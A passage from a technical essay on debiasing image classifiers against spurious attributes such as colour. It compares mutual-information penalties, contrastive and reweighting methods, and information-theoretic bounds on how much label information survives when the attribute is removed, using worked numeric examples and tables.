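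Suppose all red images have one feature vector and all blue images another. Training then spreads the red images evenly over 50 perpendicular directions and the blue images over 50 others. The average cosine between images of the same colour falls from 1 to 0.02, and H(Z|A) rises from 0 to 5.6 bits. However, H(Z) also rises, from 1 to 6.6 bits. The features still determine the colour exactly, so I(Z;A) remains at one bit.

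If the entangling term reaches zero, the feature vectors of all images in a class point in the same direction whatever their colour, so the direction gives no information about colour once the class is known. The conditional mutual information is then zero, but I(Z;A) is not. In the two-feature example at r = 0.99, features that predict the class perfectly still carry 0.92 bits of information about colour.

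Tartaglione and colleagues tested the two terms separately and together on digits whose background colour matched the class in 99.7 percent of training images. On a test set where colour was unrelated to the class, accuracy was 33.4 percent with ordinary training, 45.7 percent with the disentangling term, 75.4 percent with the entangling term and 83.7 percent with both. Most of the gain therefore came from the entangling term, which compares images of the same digit in different colours.

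Bias-contrastive learning also relies on these comparisons. For each image i, Hong and Yang (2021), in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*, define J(i) as the images in the batch with the same target and a different attribute. Their BiasCon loss is the average over i of

−(1/|J(i)|) Σ log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ],

where the outer sum runs over j in J(i), the inner sum runs over every other image a in the batch, and τ is a constant. Lowering the loss makes zᵢ more similar to the features of images in J(i) than to the rest. The rest include images with both the same target and the same attribute, so the loss also pushes some members of a class apart, and Hong and Yang add the usual cross-entropy loss to hold the class together. Because of this tension, BiasCon does not guarantee even the conditional independence that a perfect entangling term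 would give.

Hong and Yang pair BiasCon with a second loss, BiasBal, which adds log p(y|a) to the network's score for each class during training. This term accounts for what the attribute already predicts about the target, so the network has to learn only the remaining evidence. They drop the term at test time and prove that, if the network estimates the probabilities correctly, its scores then correspond to data in which target and attribute are unrelated. The proof does not limit how much the features reveal about the attribute.

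### Orthogonality as a stand-in for independence

More recent work also uses orthogonal features as a substitute for independence. Mai and Han (2026), in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, predict emotion from speech, text and video. In one example, an ordinary model misreads a speaker who smiles while making a negative comment. Their method splits the features for each kind of input into an invariant part, used for prediction, and a spurious part. Their theory is based on minimising the mutual information between the two parts, but their training loss makes the parts orthogonal instead. They describe this as enforcing zero linear correlation, which they note is a necessary condition for independence.

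Zero correlation does not guarantee zero mutual information. Suppose a feature is always 0 for red images and is −1 or +1 with equal probability for blue images. Its average is zero for both colours, so its correlation with colour is zero. But its absolute value, which a network can compute with only two hidden units, determines the colour exactly. If the colours are equally common, the mutual information between the feature and colour is therefore one bit.

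The loss that Mai and Han use is weaker still. It takes the dot product of each sample's invariant vector with the spurious vectors of that sample and the others, and pushes these products towards zero. This loss can be zero even when the invariant and spurious vectors are perfectly correlated. For example, let s be +1 for red images and −1 for blue ones, and let the invariant vector be (s, s) and the spurious vector (s, −s). The dot product is then zero for every pair of images, although each image's two vectors have the same first entry.

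Removing this term lowered accuracy on a standard sentiment dataset from 89.6 to 86.9 percent, so the term seems to help. This doesn't show that the two parts became independent, because the term could help in other ways, such as by preventing the network from using the same directions for both.

### A separate classifier for each attribute value

Domain-independent training uses one encoder for all images but gives each attribute value its own final classifier, which learns only from images with that value. Wang and colleagues call this "fairness through awareness", in contrast to the "fairness through blindness" of adversarial methods, which try to hide the attribute. For coloured shapes, one classifier learns from the red images and another from the blue ones. The red classifier has to use shape because colour is constant among its images and cannot help separate the classes.

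The red classifier does learn that one class is much more common among red images, and the blue classifier learns the reverse. At test time, the method adds the two classifiers' scores for each class and picks the class with the highest total. In the two-feature example at r = 0.99, the imbalance favours one class by ln 99, or about 4.6, in the red classifier's scores and the other class by the same amount in the blue classifier's, so the two effects cancel when the scores are added. On the photographs, adding the scores gave 92.0 percent accuracy, while using only the classifier that matched each image's attribute gave 88.9 percent, barely better than ordinary training.

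This method needs attribute labels during training but not at test time. Its loss does not discourage the encoder from representing the attribute, so its success would be evidence that a classifier can avoid a shortcut while I(Z;A) stays high. It therefore fits poorly among losses said to work by lowering I(Z;A).

### Learning from a biased model's mistakes

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) needs no attribute labels. It relies on the observation that networks learn a harmful shortcut early because it is easier than the intended task. When 99 percent of digits had the colour paired with their class, a network trained to recognise digits scored 50.3 percent on unbiased test images, compared with 96.4 percent after training on unbiased data. When the task was to name the colour, with the digit as the potential shortcut, the corresponding scores were 99.97 and 100 percent.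 The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but it did harm only when the shortcut was easier to learn than the target.

The method trains two networks at once. The first is deliberately biased, using the generalised cross-entropy loss (1 − pᑫ)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct class and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is pᑫ times that of ordinary cross-entropy, so examples the network already gets right have more influence. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.01 has only a tenth of its usual influence. The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but the weight of each example is

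W = L_biased / (L_biased + L_second),

where the two terms are the networks' cross-entropy losses on that example. If colour is the easier feature, the biased network fails on the bias-conflicting images, and these receive weights close to one in training the second network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, classes the method as "be different" supervision, because it uses a biased model to make the final model different from it.

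Li and colleagues argue that the second network avoids features that are easy to learn, which are likely to be the spurious ones that share information with the attribute. This is plausible, but the weights only make the attribute a worse predictor of the target, so the encoder can still represent it. The method also cannot distinguish a shortcut from an intended feature that is equally easy to learn.

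Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, call earlier formulas of this kind heuristic and derive a weight from the data distribution. They weight each example by the inverse of the probability of its class given its attribute. If those probabilities are known, this removes the correlation between class and attribute exactly in the weighted data. Without attribute labels, they approximate the probabilities with the predictions of a biased classifier, and cap the weights so that a few examples do not dominate.

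### What the word "implicit" covers

The division between explicit and implicit methods depends on who draws it. Li and colleagues call Kim and colleagues' method explicit and BlindEye implicit, although both push an attribute classifier's output towards uniform. Kim and colleagues' entropy term and BlindEye's confusion loss both lower a KL divergence between that output and the uniform distribution, but they take the two distributions in opposite order. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), on melanoma classification, combines the confusion loss with gradient reversal.

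*SABAF* (2023), the extended version of Li and colleagues' paper, adds domain-invariant learning to the implicit group. These methods map data from different sources to features with indistinguishable distributions. Gradient reversal was originally used for this purpose, so it can be classed as either implicit or explicit.

Müller and Berens distinguish implicit from explicit methods differently. They say that adversarial training removes information about the confounder implicitly, through competing objectives, and reserve "explicit" for methods that minimise a measure of dependence between two parts of the representation. One of their measures, distance correlation, is zero only when the two parts are independent, so it would detect the absolute-value relationship that ordinary correlation misses. They also count maximum mean discrepancy as explicit, although it doesn't measure dependence.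 It compares the distributions of the two parts, so it would be zero if one part were an exact copy of the other, even though the parts would be completely dependent.

A more useful distinction is what each loss would guarantee if training minimised it perfectly.

| Method | Attribute labels | Guarantee about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| BlindEye | Yes, possibly from other images | I(Z;A) = 0 if the attribute classifier is exact |
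| EnD, disentangling term | Yes | None |
| EnD, entangling term | Yes | Feature directions are independent of the attribute within each class |
| BiasCon | Yes | None |
| Orthogonality (Mai and Han) | No | None |
| Domain-independent training | Yes | None |
| Learning from Failure | No | None |

### When the bias-conflicting examples run out

Suppose the two-feature example has 10,000 training images. At r = 0.99, about 9,900 are bias-aligned and 100 are bias-conflicting, with about 50 of the latter in each class. At r = 1, there are no bias-conflicting images.

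Learning from Failure can make good use of 100 images. If the biased network has learned only colour and the second network has learned nothing yet, the second network gives each class a probability of 0.5, and the weights depend on how confident the biased network is.

| Probability the biased network gives the class matching the colour | Weight of an aligned image | Weight of a conflicting image | Conflicting images' share of total weight |
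|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.132 | 0.769 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.869 | 38% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.909 | 86% |

Without weighting, the share would be 1 percent. At 50 percent, colour no longer predicts the target in the weighted data, and above that it predicts the wrong class. The formula isn't designed to produce a 50 percent share, so it may correct too little or too much. Even an imperfect correction encourages the model to use shape, because shape is right for every image.

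At r = 1, the biased network fits every image using colour. If the shades do not vary, all the images have the same loss and therefore the same weight. The second network is then trained as usual but with smaller steps, so the method does not make it more likely to use shape. Do and colleagues' weights are also all equal, because the probability of each class given its colour is one, which makes every weight one. Their causal justification assumes that every class has some chance of occurring with every attribute value, which is false at r = 1.

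In domain-independent training with r = 0.99, each classifier trains on 4,950 images of one class and 50 of the other. The loss on those 50 images encourages it to learn shape, though it may learn poorly from so few. At r = 1, the red classifier trains on only one class and the blue classifier on only the other. Each can lower its loss towards zero by giving the same answer for every image, so training doesn't encourage it to learn shape or colour. The sum of their scores on a new image then depends on arbitrary details of training.

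Methods that compare pairs run into difficulty sooner, because they need conflicting images in the same batch. At r = 0.99, a random batch of 32 has an 85 percent chance of containing no conflicting image from a given class. Hong and Yang therefore sample rare combinations more often, up to a limit. This can work even with very few conflicting images. On digits with 99.9 percent alignment, or about 60 conflicting images in a training set of 60,000, BiasCon reached 94.5 percent accuracy, compared with 11.8 percent for ordinary training. At r = 1, however, J(i) is empty for every image, and sampling cannot create the missing pairs. Tartaglione and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for their entangling term.

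They add that the disentangling term can always be applied. But at r = 1, any two images with the same colour also have the same class, so the term pushes apart images that the classifier should keep together. Even at r = 0.99, 98 percent of same-colour pairs have the same class.

The change is clearest in BiasBal. At r = 0.99, before the network has learned anything, the added term gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 for aligned images and 0.01 for conflicting ones. Each image's gradient with respect to each class score has a magnitude of one minus that probability, so the magnitudes sum to 99 for the 9,900 aligned images and also to 99 for the 100 conflicting ones. At r = 1, the added term is zero for the correct class and minus infinity for the other. The loss is then zero whatever the network outputs, so the network can't learn from it.

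BlindEye's confusion loss does not use the target, so it works the same way with or without conflicting images. But if the attribute labels come from the same images, shape predicts colour perfectly at r = 1, so the loss penalises the network for representing either.

Alvi and colleagues nevertheless report gains in such a case. They trained a network to predict sex from faces where all the women were under 30 and all the men over 40, or the reverse. On balanced test images, removing age information raised accuracy from 70 to 86 percent in one case and from 62 to 82 percent in the other. They had pretrained the network to recognise faces in another dataset and kept its convolutional layers fixed, so it could use features that the biased images had not shaped. Tartaglione and colleagues report much smaller gains for the same method, which they call BlindEye, on a similar split of the same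 collection: only 1.1 and 0.2 points on the general test set. The test sets differ, but the loss does not seem to produce large improvements reliably.

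## The upper bound: how much label information survives removal of the attribute

The losses described so far fail at r = 1 for different reasons. Li and colleagues looked for a limit that no choice of loss could avoid. They proved that for any target Y, attribute A and representation Z,

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A).

The left side is the information the features Z contain about the label. Li and colleagues treat it as the best attainable performance, because the classifier receives only Z. The right side is the information about the attribute that remains in Z, plus the bias strength, H(Y|A). If a penalty removes the attribute completely, Z can contain at most H(Y|A) of information about the label.

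### The proof and the extreme case

The proof takes three steps:

1. The features reveal at least as much about the label and the attribute together as about the label alone, so I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,A).
2. The chain rule splits the information about the pair into two parts: I(Z;Y,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A).
3. Once the attribute is known, the features cannot remove more uncertainty about the label than there is, so I(Z;Y|A) = H(Y|A) − H(Y|Z,A) ≤ H(Y|A).

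No step depends on the network, the loss or the number of training images, so the result covers every debiasing method.

The inequality is older than its use in this field. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage*, proved it for a problem in privacy, where someone wants to publish useful data while revealing little about a private variable. They start from an identity that also shows what the inequality leaves out. In the notation used here, it is

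I(Z;Y) = I(Z;A) + H(Y|A) − I(Z;A|Y) − H(Y|Z,A).

Step 1 of the proof drops I(Z;A|Y), the dependence between features and attribute within each class. Step 3 drops H(Y|Z,A), the uncertainty about the label that remains when the features and attribute are known. The two sides of the bound are equal only when both terms are zero.

Under extreme bias, H(Y|A) = 0 and the theorem becomes I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A), so features with no information about the attribute have none about the label. This also follows from the definition of independence, because if the digit is a function of colour, anything independent of colour is independent of the digit. On such data, a classifier that uses these features can do no better than guess. In the pooled COVID-19 radiographs, for example, features that contained no information about an image's source would contain none about the diagnosis, even if the disease were plainly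 visible in the images.

The same reasoning applies when the aim is to preserve the whole input rather than a label. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the limit I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A) for features Z independent of A, and credits earlier work by Calmon and colleagues. Removing a binary attribute lowers this limit by at most one bit, which is a tiny part of the information in a photograph. But a binary label contains at most one bit, so removing the attribute can remove all of that information.

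### How much information can actually survive

Zamani and colleagues show that the ceiling H(Y|A) is reachable when the attribute is a function of the label. For example, suppose all even digits are red, all odd digits are blue, and the ten digits are equally common. A representation could record only which of the pairs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9 a digit belongs to. Each pair has one red and one blue digit, so the representation contains no information about colour, but it provides log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits about the digit, which equals H(Y|A).

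In the two-feature example, the true maximum is lower than the ceiling. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculate it for a binary target and a binary attribute, assuming that the input determines both. If Δ is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive labels, the most label information that features independent of the attribute can contain is

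H(Y) − Δ H(A).

In the two-feature example, H(Y) and H(A) are both one bit and Δ = 2r − 1, so the maximum is 2 − 2r bits. At r = 0.9 this is 0.20 bits, less than half of the theorem's upper bound of 0.47 bits.

An encoder can reach this maximum by outputting the class of only some images. Suppose red usually goes with class 1 and blue with class 0. At r = 0.9, 1,000 images include 450 red and 50 blue images of class 1, and 50 red and 450 blue images of class 0. The encoder outputs the class of all 100 bias-conflicting images and of 50 randomly chosen images from each of the two large groups. For the other 800, it outputs "unknown". Among the 500 red images, the output is "class 1" 50 times, "class 0" 50 times and "unknown" 400 times. The counts for blue images are the same, so the output is independent of colour. It gives the class of one image in five and no information about the class of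 the rest, which amounts to 0.2 bits.

This encoder has to look at colour in order to hide it, since it treats a red image of class 1 differently from a blue one. An encoder that ignored colour could not do the same. Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder (2015), in *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy*, prove that if two binary variables are dependent, anything computed from one of them alone and independent of the other contains no information about either. For the two-feature example, the proof is one line. If Z depends only on shape, then for any value z,

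P(z|red) − P(z|blue) = (2r − 1) [P(z|class 1) − P(z|class 0)].

Unless r = 0.5, the left side can be zero only if z is equally likely in both classes. Any useful representation of shape therefore reveals something about colour, even at r = 0.6. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (2017) reports a similar result for normally distributed variables, where complete privacy is possible only if the encoder can also observe the private variable.

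*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) states the general version for fairness research. When the rate of positive labels differs between two groups, features that are independent of the group both overall and within each class carry no information about the label. In the two-feature example, shape is already independent of colour within each class, so also requiring independence overall makes shape useless for predicting the label.

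### A limit on error rates

Information in bits does not translate directly into accuracy. At r = 0.9, a representation with 0.47 bits of label information could still allow up to 88 percent accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the much stricter limit mentioned earlier, that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference between their rates of positive labels.

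Their proof uses the fact that a classifier's error rate in a group is at least the difference between its rate of positive predictions and the group's share of positive labels. If 90 percent of red images belong to class 1 and the classifier assigns only 60 percent of red images to that class, it must misclassify at least 30 percent of them. When predictions are independent of colour, both groups have the same rate of positive predictions, q. If the groups' shares of positive labels are π₀ and π₁, the error rates are at least |π₀ − q| and |π₁ − q|. By the triangle inequality, these sum to at least |π₀ − π₁|, whatever the value of q.

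In the two-feature example, the true rates are r and 1 − r, so the error rates sum to at least 2r − 1. The groups are equally large, so the average error is at least r − 0.5 and accuracy on data like the training data is at most 1.5 − r. The encoder described above reaches this limit at r = 0.9. A classifier using it correctly labels the 200 images whose class the encoding reveals and half of the other 800, or 60 percent of all images.

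| r | Theorem's ceiling H(Y\|A), bits | True maximum, bits | Highest accuracy the ceiling allows | Highest accuracy under Zhao and Gordon's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 99.7% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 88% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 80% | 55% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 67% | 51% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

All the figures in this table are for features exactly independent of colour, on data with the training correlation. The fourth column comes from Fano's inequality, which links the uncertainty remaining about a label to the lowest possible error rate.

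Zhao and Gordon point out that their bound counts both groups equally, so overall error can be low even if a minority group has a high error rate. Suppose 95 percent of people belong to a group where 90 percent of labels are positive, and the rest belong to a group where 10 percent are. A classifier that is perfect for the majority must predict positive labels for 90 percent of the minority to satisfy parity. It is then wrong for at least 80 percent of the minority, but its overall accuracy can still be 96 percent. Because of this trade-off, *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) considers equal error rates across groups instead, a criterion that a perfect classifier can satisfy.

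Zhao and Gordon's bound also covers features that retain some of the attribute. If the rates of positive predictions differ by g, their lower limit on the summed errors becomes |π₀ − π₁| − g. Li and colleagues cite this coverage as a difference between their theorem and Zhao and Gordon's bound, but their theorem's actual advantages are that it handles any number of classes and attribute values without changes and refers directly to the quantity that the penalty measures.

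When the attribute predicts the label weakly, removing it can reduce accuracy only slightly. Zhao and Gordon trained a network with an adversary on the Adult census benchmark, where 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women have high incomes. Knowing a person's sex removes only about 5 percent of the uncertainty about income. With a penalty weight of 5, the gap in positive predictions fell from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points, while the overall error rose only from 15.7 to 16.6 percent. Raising the weight to 50 narrowed the gap by only another 0.4 points and increased the error to 20.1 percent. The two groups' error rates then summed to 36.0 points, while the bound required only 16.9, so most of that error was not an unavoidable result of parity.

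### Guarantees for every population

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no representation can guarantee demographic parity on every population unless it is constant, and therefore useless.

Lechner and colleagues start with any classifier that does not always give the same answer. Some people in one group must receive one answer, and some people in the other group must receive the opposite answer. A population made up half of the first set and half of the second then has a positive rate of 100 percent in one group and zero in the other. They give the example of university admissions, where applicants change between programmes and from year to year, so a representation designed for one set of applicants may not give parity for another. They accept that parity is achievable when the designer knows the population's distribution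 and it stays fixed.

Li and colleagues relate this result to their own by describing it as a case of extreme bias, where the task is to predict the attribute itself. That description does not match the proof, because Lechner and colleagues change the population, and their argument about parity needs no target, since parity depends only on predictions and group membership. The two results overlap only in that the constructed population makes the prediction a perfect indicator of the group. But Li and colleagues are right that Lechner and colleagues' result does not rule out parity for a particular task on a particular population.

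The output of the encoder from the two-feature example is exactly independent of colour at r = 0.9. If colours become random, half of the red images belong to class 0. The encoder outputs the class of all of these, but of only one in nine red images of class 1. The pattern is reversed for blue images, so the output now reveals a good deal about colour. Even a penalty of exactly zero on the training data therefore does not guarantee independence once the correlation changes.

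### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is correct, but three features of it limit what it implies about shortcuts.

The bound applies to one distribution at a time. H(Y|A) is low because colour predicts class in the training data, so the bound limits information about the label only in those data. A classifier built to resist shortcuts has to work when that correlation is gone. If colours are random, H(Y|A) is one bit, which equals the label's entropy, so the bound no longer restricts anything.

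Exact independence in training still lowers accuracy on the new data, but by less. With random colours, half of the images are bias-conflicting, and the encoder above classifies all of them correctly. It identifies the class of one in nine aligned images and guesses the rest, so it is right on five in nine. Its overall accuracy is 78 percent, compared with 60 percent on data like the training data. No classifier that satisfies parity at r = 0.9 can do better on random colours, because errors on the common, aligned combinations do the most to equalise the two colours' rates. For other values of r above 0.5, the limit is 1/2 + 1/(4r). It falls to 76 percent at r = 0.95 and approaches 75 percent as r approaches 1, whereas the limit on training accuracy falls to 50 percent.

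The theorem also does little to constrain features that retain the attribute. Once I(Z;A) reaches I(Y;A), the right side is at least I(Y;A) + H(Y|A) = H(Y). Features can never contain more than H(Y) of information about the label, so the theorem then excludes nothing. In the two-feature example at r = 0.9, this happens once the features contain 0.53 bits of information about colour, out of a possible one bit.

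The most important case is a representation of shape alone. Shape always matches the target, so I(Z;Y) is one bit. It also contains exactly as much information about colour as the target does, so I(Z;A) = I(Y;A) = 0.53 bits at r = 0.9. The theorem's right side is therefore 0.53 + 0.47 = 1 bit, which equals I(Z;Y). The table compares this representation with others at r = 0.9, using the best classifier for the training data in each case.

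| What the features contain | I(Z;A), bits | Theorem's limit, bits | I(Z;Y), bits | Accuracy on training distribution | Accuracy with random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| As much as possible while independent of colour | 0 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 60% | 78% |
| Shape only | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Colour only | 1.00 | 1.47 | 0.53 | 90% | 50% |
| Shape and colour | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

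The theorem therefore rules out a useful representation with zero dependence on the attribute when the bias is extreme, and limits how useful one can be when the bias is strong. A representation that ignores the shortcut can still be useful. Zhao, Dan and colleagues prove that if the features retain all the information about the label, the smallest value I(Z;A) can take is I(Y;A). Features that encode only shape reach this minimum. The remaining dependence comes from the correlation between class and colour in the data, and no encoder could remove it without also losing information about the class.

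Matsui Smola and Smola express the same trade-off in terms of error rates. For a binary decision, they call the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates the predictive signal. The product of this signal and the difference between the groups' rates of positive labels is at most the sum of two fairness violations. The first is the gap between the groups' overall rates of positive predictions, and the second is the larger of the same gaps measured within each class. At r = 0.9, the two violations must therefore total at least 0.8 if predictions are perfect. A classifier based on shape has an overall gap of exactly 0.8 and no gap within either class.

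Li and colleagues say their fairness criterion is demographic parity. The shape classifier fails it at r = 0.9, so the theorem describes a real conflict when demographic parity is the goal. The same classifier is ideal for robustness, and the theorem does not prevent finding it.

### Whether the bound explains the observed decline

Li and colleagues trained several debiasing methods on coloured digits and found that accuracy on randomly coloured test images fell as the colours became more predictive of the label. They argue that the theorem "explains the gradual decline" because label information cannot exceed H(Y|A) once the attribute has been removed, but this claim is stronger than the theorem supports.

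The explanation assumes that I(Z;A) is zero, but in tests on photographs and census records with extreme bias, the methods left nearly as much information about the attribute as ordinary training did. *SABAF*, the extended version of the paper, states that the methods beat random guessing because they do not completely remove the bias. Because the networks retained so much information about the attribute, the upper bound on label information was too high to force accuracy down. The decline in accuracy also appeared on test images with random colours, whereas the theorem's H(Y|A) describes the training data.

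Li and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty, which is that ordinary training also becomes less accurate as the bias grows, even though it has no penalty and its features can retain everything about the attribute. They explain this by optimisation, since a network is likely to learn a highly predictive attribute. The same cause could explain why the debiasing methods decline. If a penalty stops having much effect, the network learns colour for the same reason as an unpenalised one.

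Results at very strong correlation also count against the remark. When 99.9 percent of digits have their usual colour and the exceptions are spread evenly, H(Y|A) is about 0.015 bits, out of 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the digit. Under the theorem's ceiling, a classifier using colour-independent features would have to be close to chance. BiasCon was highly accurate at this level of correlation, because it does not require the features to be independent of colour.

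Measurements of the three quantities cannot support the explanation either. Li and colleagues estimated them for networks trained on CelebA and found that the inequality held every time. It holds for any three variables, so a violation would have indicated a faulty estimate, and finding none does not explain why accuracy fell. Matsui Smola and Smola compared their own limit with three kinds of fair representation learning on Adult, COMPAS and Californian census data. Most of the trained models retained much less predictive signal than the limit allowed, so something other than the limit was restricting them.

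The theorem does help explain why I(Z;A) stays high when the bias is strong. Rearranging it gives I(Z;A) ≥ I(Z;Y) − H(Y|A), so features that predict the training labels well must retain information about the attribute. Li and colleagues suggest that the methods favoured accuracy over removing the attribute, probably because their objectives gave accuracy more weight. The bound is consistent with this explanation, but a network that used only shape would also have a high I(Z;A), so a high value does not show that the network has learned the shortcut.

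## What the penalty charges for: marginal and conditional independence

Training trades the penalty against the classification loss, so I(Z;A) does not have to reach zero. In the two-feature example, we can work out exactly which representation gives the best trade-off. The calculation below follows from the definitions and does not come from a published source.

### Four representations compared

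For a given representation, the lowest cross-entropy loss that any classifier can reach is H(Y|Z), which equals H(Y) − I(Z;Y). Minimising the loss plus λ I(Z;A) therefore means maximising

score = I(Z;Y) − λ I(Z;A).

This penalty is marginal because it measures dependence on colour across all images, without separating the classes. Let m = I(Y;A) = 1 − h(r) bits. Shape scores 1 − λm, colour scores m − λ, the two together score 1 − λ, and a constant scores 0. Shape therefore leads colour by (1 + λ)h(r) and the combination by λh(r). With λ = 0.5, the scores in bits are as follows.

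| r | Shape | Colour | Shape and colour | Constant | Shape's lead over colour | Shape's lead over both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.99 | −0.47 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.46 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No representation scores higher than shape if λ is at most 1. By the theorem of Li and colleagues, I(Z;A) is at least I(Z;Y) − H(Y|A), so the score is at most (1 − λ) I(Z;Y) + λh(r). This bound is largest when I(Z;Y) is one bit, where it equals 1 − λm, the score of shape. The objective therefore has the right optimum for every r below 1, but shape's advantage shrinks to zero as r approaches 1.

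Ordinary training contributes h(r) to the lead over colour, because predicting from colour misclassifies the bias-conflicting images, and the penalty contributes another λh(r). The penalty therefore increases an advantage that the data already provide, and both terms shrink at the same rate as conflicting images become rarer.

A larger λ widens the lead, but the penalty also lowers shape's score. Above λ = 1/m, a constant scores better than shape. This limit is 34 at r = 0.6, 1.88 at r = 0.9 and 1.09 at r = 0.99. The colour-independent encoder described above, which reveals the class of one image in five at r = 0.9, overtakes shape at an even lower λ. It scores 2 − 2r whatever the value of λ, so at r = 0.9 it scores better than shape once λ passes 1.51.

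Small margins matter because networks detect shape imperfectly, especially early in training. Suppose the shape feature is right only some of the time, independently of colour. At r = 0.9 and without a penalty, shape must be right in more than 90 percent of images to score better than colour. With λ = 0.5, about 63 percent is enough. At r = 0.99, the same penalty lowers the requirement only from 99 to about 97 percent. If λ is above m, a constant scores better than colour alone. But at r = 0.99, the usable range of λ is only 0.92 to 1.09, because above 1.09 a constant beats even a perfect shape feature.

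When r = 1 and shape predicts the label imperfectly, colour has the best score for any λ below 1 and a constant has the best score for any λ above 1, so no setting favours shape. In practice, intended features are sometimes no more informative than the shortcut. *FiLoRA* (2026) compared features in RAVDESS, a controlled collection of emotional recordings, and found that facial expression and superficial visual features had similar mutual information with the label.

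The chain rule shows where the cost to shape comes from. For any representation,

I(Z;A) = I(Z;A|Y) + [I(Z;Y) − I(Z;Y|A)].

The first term measures dependence on colour within each class. It is zero for shape and h(r) for colour. The bracket is m for both, because both features predict the part of the target that colour predicts. At r = 0.99, the penalty is one bit for colour and 0.92 bits for shape, so only 0.08 bits of the penalty on colour are specific to the shortcut.

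### Independence by using the shortcut in reverse

A large enough λ can push I(Z;A) close to zero while the features still predict the target. By the theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola, features that are independent of the attribute both overall and within each class carry no information about a binary target correlated with the attribute. For such a target, useful features with I(Z;A) = 0 must therefore depend on the attribute within at least one class. With more than two classes, they need not, because some differences between classes can be unrelated to the attribute, as with the pairs of red and blue digits in the previous section.

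The dependence also runs opposite to the correlation between colour and class in the training data. Suppose red usually goes with class 1, and a classifier answers "class 1" more often for class 1 than for class 0 among images of the same colour. If, within each class, it gave that answer at least as often for red images as for blue ones, it would give it more often for red images overall, because a larger share of them belong to class 1. To equalise the overall rates, it must answer "class 1" less often for red images than for blue ones in at least one class, and so treat red as evidence against class 1.

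The colour-independent encoder does this at r = 0.9. In class 1, it reveals the class of every blue image but only one in nine red images. Its I(Z;A) is zero, but its I(Z;A|Y) is 0.27 bits. Shape, which ignores colour, has an I(Z;A) of 0.53 bits and an I(Z;A|Y) of zero. If the marginal penalty has a high enough weight, the total loss is therefore lower for the encoder that uses colour than for the one that ignores it.

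*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) found the same effect in a regression problem with an exact solution. Two hidden quantities, s₁ and s₂, have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. A model estimates both from x₁ and x₂, a noisy measurement of each. It computes one feature for each quantity, and the marginal penalty forces the two features to be independent. The results below match a noise variance of 0.1, although the paper gives it as 0.01.

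| Training | Weight on own measurement | Weight on the other measurement | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.81 | 0.14 | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Marginal independence | 1.07 | −0.46 | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Conditional independence | 1 | 0 | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Without a penalty, the model estimates s₁ partly from x₂. This improves the estimate while the correlation lasts, because x₂ helps average out the noise in x₁, but it reduces accuracy once the correlation disappears. Under marginal independence, the model still uses x₂, but with the opposite sign and more than three times the weight. It subtracts 0.46 times x₂ from its estimate of s₁, even though x₂ and s₁ are positively correlated. The result is worse than no penalty, both on data with the correlation and on data without it.

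If the measurements were exact, ordinary training would recover both quantities perfectly, whatever their correlation. By the same formulas, enforcing marginal independence would then make the weight on the other measurement −0.67 and limit the variance explained in training to 80 percent, so noise is not the cause.

Funke and colleagues also prove a general version. If two attributes share information, and training makes the features for one independent of the features for the other, at least one set of features must lose information about its own attribute. Their proof is long, but a short one follows from the data-processing inequality. If each attribute were recoverable from its own features, the attributes could share no more information than the features do, which is zero.

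### Conditioning on the label

A conditional penalty replaces I(Z;A) with I(Z;A|Y). This removes the bracketed term in the chain-rule formula and penalises only the dependence between Z and A within classes. In the two-feature example, shape then scores 1, colour scores m − λh(r), the two together score 1 − λh(r), and a constant still scores 0.

For a given λ, conditioning leaves shape's leads over colour and over the combination unchanged, so the objective is no better at telling shape from colour. But conditioning reduces the penalty on shape to zero, so a constant can never score higher than shape, and developers can raise λ to make up for a small h(r). At r = 0.99, λ = 6 gives shape a lead of 0.48 bits over shape and colour together. With a marginal penalty of the same weight, shape would score −4.5, far below a constant.

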